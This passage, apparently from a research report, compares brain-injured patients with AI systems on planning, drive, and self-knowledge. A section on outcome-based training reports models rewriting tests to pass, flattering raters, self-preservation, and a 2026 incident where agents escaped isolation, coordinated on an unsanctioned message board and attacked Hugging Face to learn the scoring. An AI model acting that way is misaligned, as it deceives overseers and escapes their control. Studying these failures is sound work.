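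vmPFC patients overlooked more patterns than either of the other groups (p = 0.002 and p = 0.001), which was the clearest result. They also searched less deeply than the other brain-damaged patients (p = 0.013), but not significantly less deeply than the healthy group (p = 0.073). Their judgment of the patterns was not significantly worse than that of either group, but the differences were close to significant (p = 0.072 and p = 0.078), so the study gives little reason to think that their judgment was intact.

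A larger sample of 30 vmPFC patients, 19 other patients and 20 healthy people did a version of the two-step task with colors and shapes in place of spaceships and aliens. The researchers found no difference between the groups, but no group showed significant model-based planning, so the result is only weak evidence that vmPFC damage spares simple planning. Holton and colleagues think the groups showed so little planning partly because the participants were older and partly because the task gives little incentive to plan.

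All three groups slowed down after a rare transition, which suggests that they had learned which colors usually led to which shapes. Yet they apparently made little use of this knowledge when choosing. Testing what someone knows about a task can therefore be misleading about whether they use that knowledge to plan.

Loss of a self-model is unlikely to explain why the vmPFC patients played badly. They could see the whole board, and the game requires no knowledge of one's own past or personality. Holton and colleagues consider two explanations for the shallower search, a poorer map of how one position leads to another and too much weight on immediate gains. They suggest that the overlooked patterns could come from a failure to combine all the relevant information or to direct attention to what is valuable. Their measures can't distinguish between these explanations.

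McCormick and colleagues report that patients with vmPFC damage could describe a single moment from a future event in as much detail as healthy people, while patients with hippocampal damage could not. But the vmPFC patients had trouble imagining longer events, and their descriptions lacked the sense of one thing leading to another. If they have similar trouble moving from one imagined position to the next in a game, that could also limit how far ahead they search.

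### Gambling and everyday errands

The Iowa gambling task tests whether people learn to give up large immediate gains that lead to larger losses. Participants draw cards from several decks without knowing which decks are good. Suppose a risky deck pays $100 per card but costs $1,250 in penalties over every ten cards, a net loss of $250. A safe deck pays $50 per card and costs $250 in penalties over every ten cards, a net gain of $250. Healthy people usually come to prefer the safe decks. Their skin also begins to conduct electricity slightly better before they choose, a sign of emotional arousal.

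According to McCormick and colleagues, vmPFC patients keep drawing from the risky decks and don't show this anticipatory response. They seem to base their choices mostly on the last few outcomes. They also typically discount delayed rewards more steeply than healthy people, although Holton and colleagues note conflicting results. Patients with hippocampal damage don't learn to prefer the safe decks either, but they don't prefer the risky ones, and their skin responses are stronger than normal. In *No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*, Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues likewise describe a person with episodic amnesia who did not become reckless.

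The two groups can therefore do equally badly for different reasons. The hippocampal patients seem not to learn which outcomes each deck leads to, while the vmPFC patients seem to lack a value signal that lets distant losses count against immediate gains. This interpretation fits the results on delayed rewards, but it is an inference from group averages. The two areas are also closely connected, so damage to one can disrupt the other.

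Patients with vmPFC damage can also do well on tests in the clinic and still have trouble in daily life. Those in Holton and colleagues' study did as well as patients with damage elsewhere on tests of working memory, attention and abstract reasoning. But in a study McCormick and colleagues describe, vmPFC patients sent to a shopping mall with a list of errands made more mistakes and completed fewer errands than healthy people or patients with other frontal damage. The study didn't establish whether they had become distracted, got lost or forgotten what was on the list.

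The behavior of L.G., a patient with vmPFC damage, suggests an explanation. He set off correctly from the center of his hometown toward his workplace, then turned toward a place where he had worked for 25 years. When he arrived, he could say where he should have gone. He did much better when the researcher kept reminding him of the destination. L.G. evidently still knew the way, but an old habit overrode his goal. The reminders supplied the goal from outside, as a scaffold does when it includes the goal in each new query.

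Phineas Gage, a railroad foreman who survived an iron rod passing through the front of his head in 1848, seems to have had a similar difficulty. His doctor, John Harlow, wrote that Gage had carried out his plans energetically before the accident. Afterward, he made many plans but abandoned them almost as soon as he made them. Harlow's account is anecdotal, and no one tested Gage's reasoning with modern methods. Still, both cases suggest that working out a plan is partly separate from keeping to it. A system that just answers questions about plans would need only the first ability.

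### A chess network trained to predict

A system can also produce good moves without searching at the time it chooses them. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to estimate how likely each legal chess move was to lead to a win. The correct answers in training came from Stockfish, a chess program that searches through many lines of play. The trained network rated each move without an explicit search, and a program that always chose the highest-rated move played strong chess.

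In this design, the goal of winning is in the training labels, the answers the network learned to match. Training rewarded accurate ratings rather than victories, so a correct low rating for a blunder counted as much as a correct high rating for a winning move. Adding a rule for choosing a move introduces a preference between moves and turns the move-rater into a player. With a rule to pick the lowest-rated move, the same network would help a program lose.

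The labels depend on a goal, however, because each one gives a chance of winning. Someone who wanted to know which move would make the game last longest, or confuse a beginner most, would need different labels. Geerts and colleagues' model can be used to answer new questions because it stores the map and the rewards separately, whereas a network trained only on chances of winning has learned the two combined. The labels also came from a program that had itself searched for ways to win. The network is therefore good evidence that a predictor can reproduce the results of goal-directed planning without favoring an outcome itself, but not that such knowledge could develop without a goal at some earlier stage.

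A network that does no explicit search may still look ahead internally. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the part of the chess program Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves immediately. In certain positions, disturbing the network's activity on the squares involved in a future move had an unusually large effect on the move it proposed now. Some components also carried information between the squares of later moves and those of earlier ones. In positions where Leela had found a single best line, a simple program that read the network's internal activity predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

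*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) extended this work to longer sequences and alternative moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that a chess network's learned expectations about which moves are good can override its look-ahead. Leela learned from games in which it played to win, so it shows that look-ahead can develop without anyone programming it, but not that it can develop without a goal in training.

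### Planning inside language models

Language models can provide better evidence on that point, because their first stage of training rewards only the prediction of text. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, yet some passages seem to require information about how a sentence will continue. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a strict standard for calling this planning. The model must internally represent a later word, and that representation must both cause the model to write the word and shape the words before it. If a model represented "Austin" before writing "is" in "The capital of Texas is Austin", that alone wouldn't count as planning, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

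One of their tests used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model must already represent something about the noun that follows. In a Qwen-3 model with 14 billion parameters, Hanna and Ameisen found features (patterns of activity that stand for particular concepts) for "accountant". Turning these features off made the model less likely to write "an". The two smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a". Middle-sized models were also often wrong, but did much better when the researchers made the relevant features five times as strong.

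This is planning over a distance of one word. Rhyming couplets require planning further ahead, because the second line has to lead naturally to the rhyme. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line that ended in "grab it". They found that changing a feature for "rabbit" changed both the final word of the next line and the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen found much less of this planning in Qwen-3 models. The larger ones produced a correct rhyme more than half the time, and often identified a rhyme in advance, but seldom built the line around it.

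In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) compared models from three families with up to 70 billion parameters. They first trained simple programs to predict the coming rhyme from a model's internal activity at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. These programs worked well for the largest model in each family. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. If the model was using this activity to choose its rhyme, its second line should now end with the other rhyme.

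In Gemma-3-27B, the replacement changed the rhyme up to 63% of the time. Ma and Rui traced most of this effect to five attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The replacement had almost no effect in the largest Qwen and Llama models, because they kept using the last word of the first line. The rhyme was readable at the line break in all three models, but only Gemma used it there. Finding information in a model therefore doesn't show that the model uses it, just as some people noticed rare transitions but didn't use them to plan.

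Two other studies suggest that planning varies with the task. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2026) found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task, and that the model keeps information about correct continuations it doesn't use. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning* (2025) reports that Gemma-2-2B improvised on the poem task that Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned for. Gemma planned on some programming problems but improvised on other, very similar ones.

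*Detecting and Characterizing Planning* also compared the base version of Gemma-2-2B with the version trained to follow instructions. The later training refined planning that was already present in the base model. This is the most direct evidence here that some planning can develop from predicting text, before any training rewards the model for achieving an outcome. Planning could develop this way because a model that can tell where a line is heading can predict the next word more accurately. But this was a small model, and it learned from poems and programs written by people who were planning.

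The goal in these examples is also temporary, since the rhyme comes from the prompt and matters only until the end of the line. Even so, a model that builds a line around "rabbit" is choosing its own words to reach an outcome, which a system that only reports probabilities would not need to do. Such a system would have to predict the results of other people's actions, often over months rather than a few words. Couplets are weak evidence that training on text alone would teach it to do that.

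## Reasoning on request after the loss of initiative

People with a rare disorder called loss of psychic self-activation can sit silent and idle for hours, yet answer sensibly when asked a question. The disorder usually follows damage on both sides of the brain to the basal ganglia, deep structures that help turn motives into actions. L.G., the patient who drifted toward his old workplace, had a goal but let a habit override it, whereas people with this disorder seem to have no goal until someone gives them one. Many say that their minds are empty in the meantime. They are the closest human parallel to a system that reasons on request and has no goals of its own.

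### Idle until asked

The neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues in Paris described the first modern case in *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981). A healthy young man developed brain damage after a wasp sting. He had strong compulsions without the usual anxiety or doubt, and the researchers described a "mental vacuum" instead. *Empty mind* (2002), Bernard Baars's summary of a later paper by Laplane and Bruno Dubois, adds that the man did almost nothing all day but could play high-level bridge when someone encouraged him. Bridge is a demanding though informal test of reasoning, because players have to infer which cards the others hold and plan how to play their own. Another patient lay in bed for half an hour with an unlit cigarette in his mouth, and when someone asked what he was doing, he said he was waiting for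 a light.

In 1989 Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues reported on eight patients with inertia and a loss of drive but preserved intellectual function. Scans of seven of them showed low activity in the prefrontal cortex compared with the rest of the brain, although the visible damage was mostly in the basal ganglia.

*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (Habib, 2004) gives a fuller account of a 60-year-old university professor who had several tiny strokes in the same region. He had been so energetic that he sometimes started work at three in the morning. After the strokes, he got up and ate only because he felt he ought to. Over seven years of appointments, he never started the conversation. He sat motionless in front of the neurologist until the neurologist asked the first question, then answered briefly and appropriately. When asked what he had been thinking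 about, he always said that he had been thinking of nothing.

The professor's memory was intact and his general intellectual level was high, but he did very badly on the Wisconsin card sorting test. In this test, people work out an unstated rule for sorting cards by trying possible rules and being told whether each choice was right. After 50 attempts, he had still not found the first rule. He could answer questions that someone else had framed, but he struggled when he had to come up with ideas himself, as this test requires.

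### What prompting can and cannot restore

*Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) follows a later patient, LD, and gives his test scores in detail. LD was a 26-year-old kitchen aide whose heart had stopped after a heroin overdose. When he woke from a 15-day coma, he did not speak or start any activity unless prompted, and he described his mind as completely empty. Four months after the overdose, his lack of initiative was so severe that he could finish only part of the tests.

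At 15 months, LD scored 99, against an average of 100, on Raven's progressive matrices, a reasoning test in which people choose the piece that completes a pattern. His verbal score on a standard intelligence test was 79. He could name only three words beginning with a given letter in the time allowed, while healthy people name about 16.

LD did much better when the examiner gave him cues. After a delay, he recalled five words from a list without help and 14 with cues, compared with about 14 and 15 for healthy people. On another card-sorting test, he found eight correct ways to sort the cards without help, compared with about 15 for healthy people. With explicit cues, he scored 24, slightly above the healthy average of 23.

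An examiner who tells a person what kind of word to remember or which feature to sort by has done part of the search, as well as prompting the person to start. LD may therefore have needed more than a prompt, although these results seem to show that he already had the knowledge. His score of 99 on the matrices is better evidence that he could reason, because the test includes the problem and the possible answers but no hint about the pattern.

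In other patients, encouragement alone seems to be enough. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* reports that people with the disorder pass intelligence and memory tests as long as the examiner keeps urging them to continue. Habib quotes an earlier description of patients who performed actions correctly but stopped unless someone kept prompting them. So the patients need outside help to keep going as well as to begin. In an AI system, a scaffold can provide that help by rerunning the model until it finishes its answer.

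### Separate recoveries

Many patients with the disorder also have executive deficits (problems with organizing thought and behavior, such as switching between rules). These deficits could mean that reasoning suffers when people lose their drive, but they could also come from damage to neighboring circuits that aren't involved in motivation.

LD's recovery favors the explanation that his overdose damaged neighboring circuits for motivation and cognition. Between 15 and 36 months after the overdose, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%, and he began to choose movies and go shopping without being told to. But his verbal intelligence score rose only from 79 to 84, his matrices score fell from 99 to 92, and he still had serious trouble planning anything complicated. Riveros and colleagues attribute this uneven recovery to worse damage in the upper part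 of the basal ganglia than in the lower part. They think the upper part belongs to a circuit for cognition and the lower part to one for motivation.

However, the number of words LD could produce for a given letter rose from three to nine, and his correct card sorts rose from eight to twelve. Both tasks require a person to keep generating answers, so his returning drive may have helped. Practice could also explain the gains, because he had taken the tests before.

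LD's drive returned without normal cognition. Habib describes the opposite recovery, which is more relevant to whether reasoning needs drive. A 58-year-old traveling salesman had two small strokes in the thalamus, which is part of the same motivational circuit. At first, he had problems with memory and abstract reasoning and a profound loss of initiative. The cognitive problems gradually disappeared over the next 12 months, but he was just as passive and still said that he had no thoughts. His case shows that a person can regain abstract reasoning, at least as ordinary tests measure it, while still lacking drive.

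Cases this clear are rare, and Riveros and colleagues could find very few other patients whose motivation and cognition had separated. One had damage to the lower part of the pallidum, a structure in the basal ganglia, and had lost his drive but had no executive deficit. Other patients have wider problems. *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome* (De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues, 2008) describes a patient who had lost initiative and also confabulated, producing false memories without intending to deceive anyone. A person with very little drive can therefore also give unreliable answers.

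It is also uncertain how widely the syndrome applies. Richard Levy and Bruno Dubois proposed in 2006 that apathy has three forms, with emotional, cognitive and self-activation causes. Del-Monte, Bayard and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive, Emotional, and Auto-Activation Dimensions of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease*, found little evidence for the self-activation form in Parkinson's disease, which also affects the basal ganglia. This is a reason not to assume that every apathetic patient has the same syndrome, though it doesn't cast doubt on the cases that follow focal damage.

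### Caring about money without working for it

A person who does nothing may have no preferences, or may have preferences that no longer lead to action. Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *Disconnecting force from money*, tried to tell these apart by testing 13 patients with damage to both sides of the basal ganglia and, for comparison, 13 people with Parkinson's disease who were not taking medication.

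In one task, participants squeezed a handgrip with the force the experimenters asked for. In another, they could win different sums of money, and how much they won depended on how hard they squeezed. The researchers also measured skin conductance, as in the gambling studies. The patients matched the requested force as well as the comparison group did, and their skin conductance responded to the money in much the same way. But they didn't squeeze harder when more money was at stake, whereas the people with Parkinson's disease did.

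Schmidt and colleagues concluded that the damage had disconnected the patients' actions from their emotional evaluation of rewards. The instructed task makes this more convincing, because it rules out weakness or an inability to vary their grip. The evidence about what they felt is less direct, because a skin response shows arousal, which is not quite the same as wanting the money. The comparison group also had a disease that often causes apathy, so similar responses in the two groups don't show that the patients' responses were normal.

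Other disorders of motivation suggest that people can lose initiative but keep their preferences. Palmisano, Fasotti and Bertens (2020), in *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury*, describe people with adynamia, a lack of drive after brain injury. These patients often talk about their plans and goals and know what they want to do, but have great difficulty starting.

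People with loss of psychic self-activation rarely talk about plans, and some seem to have lost preferences too. A retired police officer whom Habib treated never asked for food, even after more than 24 hours without eating. When he did eat, he seemed as satisfied with dishes he used to dislike as with his old favorites. But the case of Mr. M, who had two large brain tumors, suggests that a preference can remain even when the person shows no sign of it. He dived into his swimming pool, stopped swimming and sank, aware that he was drowning but unconcerned. When he saw his daughter dive in to rescue him, he pushed himself back to the surface.

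These patients are therefore an imperfect model of a reasoner without goals. The money experiment suggests that some of them still have preferences about outcomes but have largely stopped acting on them. They also take on goals when prompted, since a person can't play bridge well without trying to win. They most clearly lack a persistent goal that they act on without being asked. The difference matters for AI safety because an idle system might still have preferences that would affect its behavior under other conditions.

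### The empty mind

If the patients' reports of empty minds are accurate, most unprompted thinking needs some kind of drive. Habib suggests that one circuit in the basal ganglia supplies energy to separate circuits for movement and thought. Damage to that circuit would stop movement and thought from starting on their own, but an outside stimulus could still trigger either one. This would explain why patients lose spontaneous movement and thought together, although Habib calls the model speculative.

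Medical Xpress' *Dreaming is still possible even when the mind is blank* (2013) describes a study in which Isabelle Arnulf and colleagues woke patients from REM sleep, the stage in which people have most of their vivid dreams. Some patients reported dreams even though their minds were blank during the day. According to another Medical Xpress account of the study (2013), the 13 patients could often do arithmetic, sing a song or recall memories when prompted. Arnulf and colleagues think that dreams begin with "bottom-up" activity from deeper parts of the brain. So the brain can apparently produce thoughts without the drive that these patients lack, though dreaming is very different from solving a problem.

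The patients' reports of an empty mind could also be incomplete. A patient who says "nothing" may have had faint thoughts and forgotten them, or may not make the effort to describe them. There is a similar doubt about people with blindsight who deny seeing anything. But the patients' behavior fits their reports, since someone who had silently worked on problems for seven years would presumably have mentioned one of them.

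An empty mind between questions would not be a defect in a system that only answers questions. A language model computes nothing until software gives it text, so it needs no inner drive to start. Choosing what to think about next during a long problem is a harder requirement. The professor's failure to find a sorting rule suggests that the ability to answer well-framed questions may not be enough for this.

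### What reinforcement learning adds to a base model

These patients learned to reason before their injuries, so base models are better evidence about whether reasoning could develop without drive. Developers improve base models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes rewarded kinds of attempts more likely. In mathematics, the reward usually depends on whether the final answer is right. If this stage creates the ability to reason, reasoning may depend on training a model to achieve outcomes, but if it mostly makes an existing ability more reliable, that ability must have come from learning to predict text.

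In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this by giving base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 2%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A on 95% of attempts and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, the base model averages 16% and the trained model 47.5%. With 128 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve A and has a 92% chance of solving B, so its average is about 96%, while the trained model's is 50%. Training has made the model much more reliable but reduced the range of problems it can solve.

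Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several families of models and several kinds of problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. The base models also already assigned fairly high probability to the correct solutions that the trained models produced.

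One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues checked some solutions by hand and found valid reasoning behind correct answers to most of the hardest problems they examined. But when Xumeng Wen and colleagues counted an attempt only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, a reinforcement-trained model kept its lead over the base model on recent competition problems, even with many attempts. A base model may therefore often reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, which would be a serious weakness in a system meant to judge scientific claims.

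Another objection is that the training in these experiments was too short or too narrow. In *ProRL*, also from 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many times it tried. However, the starting model had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, so it was not a pure base model.

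Lifan Yuan and colleagues found clearer evidence of a new skill. They taught a model a set of made-up operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two of these operations. The model learned to handle new combinations, including longer ones. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems didn't have this effect. This matters for a non-agentic design, which would also have to combine what it knows.

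### Getting more from a model without rewards

Other experiments have recovered much of the benefit of reinforcement learning without changing the base model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), Constantin Venhoff and colleagues identified patterns of activity that accompany reasoning steps, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. They added these patterns to a base model's activity at moments when a model trained to reason would have taken those steps. This closed up to 91% of the performance gap between the two kinds of model on mathematics problems, with interventions on only about 12% of tokens.

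The base model in this experiment resembles LD with his cues. It could carry out the steps but didn't reliably take them at the right time without help. As with LD, though, the help included some of the thinking, because the signals about when to check or backtrack came from a model that had already learned to reason. The result therefore doesn't show that good timing can develop from prediction alone.

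Aayush Karan and Yilun Du avoided this problem in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) by using only the base model's probabilities. Their method raises the probability of each complete solution to a power and then rescales, which favors solutions that were already more likely. For example, if three possible solutions have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, raising these to the fourth power and rescaling gives the first a 61% chance. Real problems have far too many possible solutions to list, so the method repeatedly rewrites parts of a draft and tends to keep the more probable version.

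On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, this sampling method raised the accuracy of the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B from about 50% to 75%. Reinforcement learning on similar problems raised it to about 79%. On a programming test, the sampling method did slightly better than reinforcement learning. It was slow, but in January 2026 Xiaotong Ji and colleagues reported a version that ran more than ten times as fast and matched or beat a standard form of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and general questions.

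The choice of model may inflate these results. In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues found that training with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by about 21 points on the same mathematics problems, compared with about 29 points for correct rewards. Random rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, so the training must have brought out an ability the model already had. Models from other families mostly didn't benefit from random rewards. Qwen2.5-Math's training text also included many solutions written by earlier, post-trained models, so some of the ability that seems to come from pure prediction may have come indirectly from training on outcomes.

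Strong evidence shows that a base model can have much more reasoning ability than its first answer reveals, and that a procedure with no reward can bring out a good deal of it. The experiments with longer training and combined operations show that we can't conclude from this that reinforcement learning never adds ability. Most of these studies used small models and problems with short, checkable answers. They provide little evidence about research that takes weeks, where a base model might never produce a complete solution for a sampling method to find.

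### Goals that come with training on outcomes

Reinforcement learning can also give a model goals that no one intended. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio distinguishes three uses of reinforcement learning. The first rewards correct answers to problems that the model first reasons through. The second rewards completing tasks in the outside world, for example with software tools. The third rewards behavior that human raters approve of, or that another AI system predicts they would approve of.

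Training uses rewards only to adjust the network, but Bengio argues that the finished system behaves as if rewards were still coming. It tends to choose actions that would have earned them, whether or not its developers wanted those actions. For example, a model might be trained to repair a program, with a reward that depends only on whether the program passes a set of tests. If an honest repair passes 60% of the time and secretly changing the tests works 95% of the time, training will favor changing the tests, even though nobody asked the model to cheat.

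Approval can mislead in the same way, because raters often prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is true. Training on their approval therefore encourages flattery. Bengio considers approval an especially vague goal because people can unknowingly reward a model for deceiving them.

Training on outcomes could also produce self-preservation, since self-preservation serves almost any goal. Agents with overlapping goals can each do better by communicating and cooperating. Bengio offers these as hypotheses about the serious incidents of 2026, in which agents escaped containment, cheated on tasks and coordinated cyberattacks.

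In one of those incidents, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be finding out how the test was scored. This fits Bengio's account well, since a system that has learned to earn high scores has a reason to learn how the scoring works.

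But we can't tell from the incident which stage of training was responsible, because such agents have been through all of them. Bengio also attributes part of the problem to imitation, because people write a great deal about survival and control. Base models are therefore not a completely safe starting point, even if reinforcement learning strengthens these aims and makes models pursue them more effectively.

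Bengio's three uses of reinforcement learning may also differ in risk. A model that answers a mathematics problem in one attempt, without tools, has few ways to earn the reward except by finding the answer, though it can still learn to guess or to reach the right answer through bad reasoning. A model that can edit files, search the internet and talk to other agents has many more ways to earn it. Developers who want better reasoning could therefore reward correct answers without also training the model to act. They would still have to check that the rewards had not given the model a preference for high scores, which might show only when it could influence those scores.

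## Reasoning with a false or missing self-model

Some people keep their memory and their drive but become badly wrong about what they can do. After a stroke that has paralyzed one side of the body, a patient may insist that the arm and leg work normally. Neurologists call this anosognosia for hemiplegia. Joseph Babinski, who first described it in 1914, excluded patients with dementia and concluded that the others weren't pretending. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes* (Langer and Bogousslavsky, 2025) reports that these patients can be accurate about other complaints, such as back pain or a hernia. When a doctor shows them that the arm doesn't move, some blame a sprain and others say they are moving it.

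Estimates of how common the condition is range from below 20% to above 50% in studies cited by *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect* (Gainotti, 2023). Part of the difference comes from when patients were assessed, because many become aware of the paralysis within three months. In one study, the rate fell from 44% to 20% over time.

Most cases follow damage to the right side of the brain, which often also causes neglect, a failure to attend to the left side of space. Patients with neglect might deny the paralysis because they never notice the left arm, but the evidence suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Gainotti (2026), in *Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia an Extended Editorial*, notes that patients still deny the weakness when an examiner shows them the limb on their right, where they can attend to it.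 In a study of 57 patients that Gainotti cites, ten knew about their weakness but not their neglect, and two showed the reverse, though two is a very small number.

The unawareness can be narrower still, affecting only the arm or only the leg, according to *Multiple Dissociations in Patients With Disorders of Body Awareness* (Bottini, Magnani and colleagues, 2018). A patient may also know that a limb has lost feeling but not that it has lost movement. Damage to one central self-model would be unlikely to have such selective effects. People seem to monitor different abilities separately, and they may also judge their confidence in what they see separately from their confidence in what they remember.

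### Signs of knowledge under the denial

Some patients behave as if they know about the paralysis they deny. Bottini and colleagues note that these patients don't usually object to staying in bed. In 2007 Nardone and colleagues found that patients with anosognosia responded more slowly when words related to paralysis appeared. In 2010 Fotopoulou and colleagues reported a similar effect when they asked patients to complete sentences with unrelated words. Sentences about disability slowed patients who denied their paralysis more than patients who acknowledged it.

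These studies are small, but a delay does show that information related to the paralysis can affect a person's processing even when they don't report it. As with blindsight, what the person says doesn't reflect all the information they have. A delay doesn't show that they secretly believe they are paralyzed.

The leading explanation of the denial is that the brain fails to compare intended movements with actual ones. When a healthy person tries to raise the left arm by 30 centimeters, the brain sends the command and predicts that much movement. If the arm stays still, the eyes and muscles signal no movement, and the person recognizes from the 30-centimeter difference that the movement failed.

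Two faults could hide that failure. If the comparison breaks down, the patient relies on the prediction alone and believes that the arm rose. The neurologist Kenneth Heilman proposed a different fault, in which the brain never prepares the movement. The prediction and the feedback are then both 0, so there is no difference to notice.

A failed comparison could explain why some patients say they have just clapped when one arm never moved. Bottini and colleagues also describe a patient whose awareness improved during electrical stimulation over the right premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. It improved only when he tried to move and had visual feedback from keeping his eyes open. But this is a single case, and researchers disagree about which areas are responsible.

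A failed comparison also doesn't explain why a patient keeps the belief after a doctor has demonstrated the paralysis. Langer and Bogousslavsky suggest that patients struggle to update beliefs formed before the stroke, and that denial may sometimes protect them emotionally. They think several causes probably act together.

### Sound reasoning from a false premise

Langer and Bogousslavsky describe these patients' intellect as broadly preserved. The unawareness doesn't accompany any one cognitive deficit, though severe cognitive decline may contribute to it. General reasoning can therefore survive a serious error in the self-model, but the error affects any plan that relies on the missing ability.

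In 1995 the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran offered patients a choice between a one-handed task with a small reward and a two-handed task, such as tying a shoelace, with a larger reward. Patients with anosognosia usually chose the two-handed task and kept choosing it after failing.

That choice is reasonable for someone who believes both hands work. Suppose the two-handed task pays $10 and the one-handed task pays $2. A person who expects to succeed 95% of the time at either would value them at $9.50 and $1.90. With one arm paralyzed, the true values are $0 and $1.90. The calculation is sound, but it starts from a false belief about the person's body.

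A true belief helps only if the person uses it. Langer and Bogousslavsky note that some patients admit that they are paralyzed but deny that it will affect what they can do. Others recognize their limitations but do not acknowledge the paralysis in an interview.

Outside information can sometimes correct the error. In his 2026 editorial, Gainotti describes a review of treatments in which error correction and self-observation, such as watching a video of oneself, gave more lasting improvements than treatments for neglect. One patient became more aware of his paralysis through video but found this so distressing that he began to avoid the sessions.

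These patients have a false self-model, which may be worse than having none, because they see no reason to check it. Someone with no opinion about their left arm would have to test it or ask. This suggests that an AI system with no information about its abilities could still plan well if it treated them as unknown and got the facts from elsewhere.

### What models can predict about themselves

Language models describe themselves fluently, but much of what they say would apply equally well to other models. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured the behavior of 12 model configurations in nine evaluations, one of which tested how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The study then asked each model to predict how its behavior would vary across situations.

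When the models had only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions and their behavior was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Seeing the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. The models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behavior at least as well, at 0.28. The average measured behavior of other models was a much better predictor, at 0.53.

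The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. Their predictions of harmful behavior were about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. By contrast, the amnesic patient D.B. described his own personality accurately but not his daughter's.

Models can also miss simple facts about what will influence them. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a school mathematics problem whose answer was 623. When they added a short piece of misleading information, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten attempts and Gemini did so in all ten. Both models had predicted that the change would make no difference, even though they were shown the original and altered problems.

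Zeng and colleagues found that models had limited ability to predict their own behavior on their benchmark. Reinforcement learning improved this ability in three model families. The researchers don't interpret the improvement as clear evidence of introspection, because a model could improve by learning how language models generally behave.

Predictions of success are especially relevant to planning. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2026) found that every model tested was overconfident about whether it would complete a task, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. The models' decisions about which tasks to attempt were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too optimistic and led to poor choices, the same kind of mistake Ramachandran's patients made. Only some models became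 less overconfident after seeing a record of their failures.

### Detecting changes in their own processing

A model can describe itself correctly without examining itself. For example, it may state that it is a transformer because its training text included that fact. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released in October 2025) sets stricter conditions for introspection. The description must be accurate, and it must depend on the internal state it describes. That dependence must work inside the model, not through the model reading its own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, since it isn't enough for the state to affect the next word.

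To test this, Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that a concept, such as text in capital letters, produced in a model. He then added the pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. With suitable settings, the best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They could do this before writing anything that revealed the concept.

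Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that models sometimes use such information. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model normally said the word was an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's earlier activity, it said it had meant to write the word. It had apparently used its earlier internal state to judge what it had intended. But Lindsey stresses that failures remain the norm, and he did not directly demonstrate the last of his conditions.

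*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) traces how models detect an injected concept. In Gemma-3-27B, one group of features produces "no" as the default answer. When an injected concept disturbs the model's activity, features in earlier layers respond by suppressing this default, which lets the model answer "yes". Different features, mostly in later layers, identify the concept.

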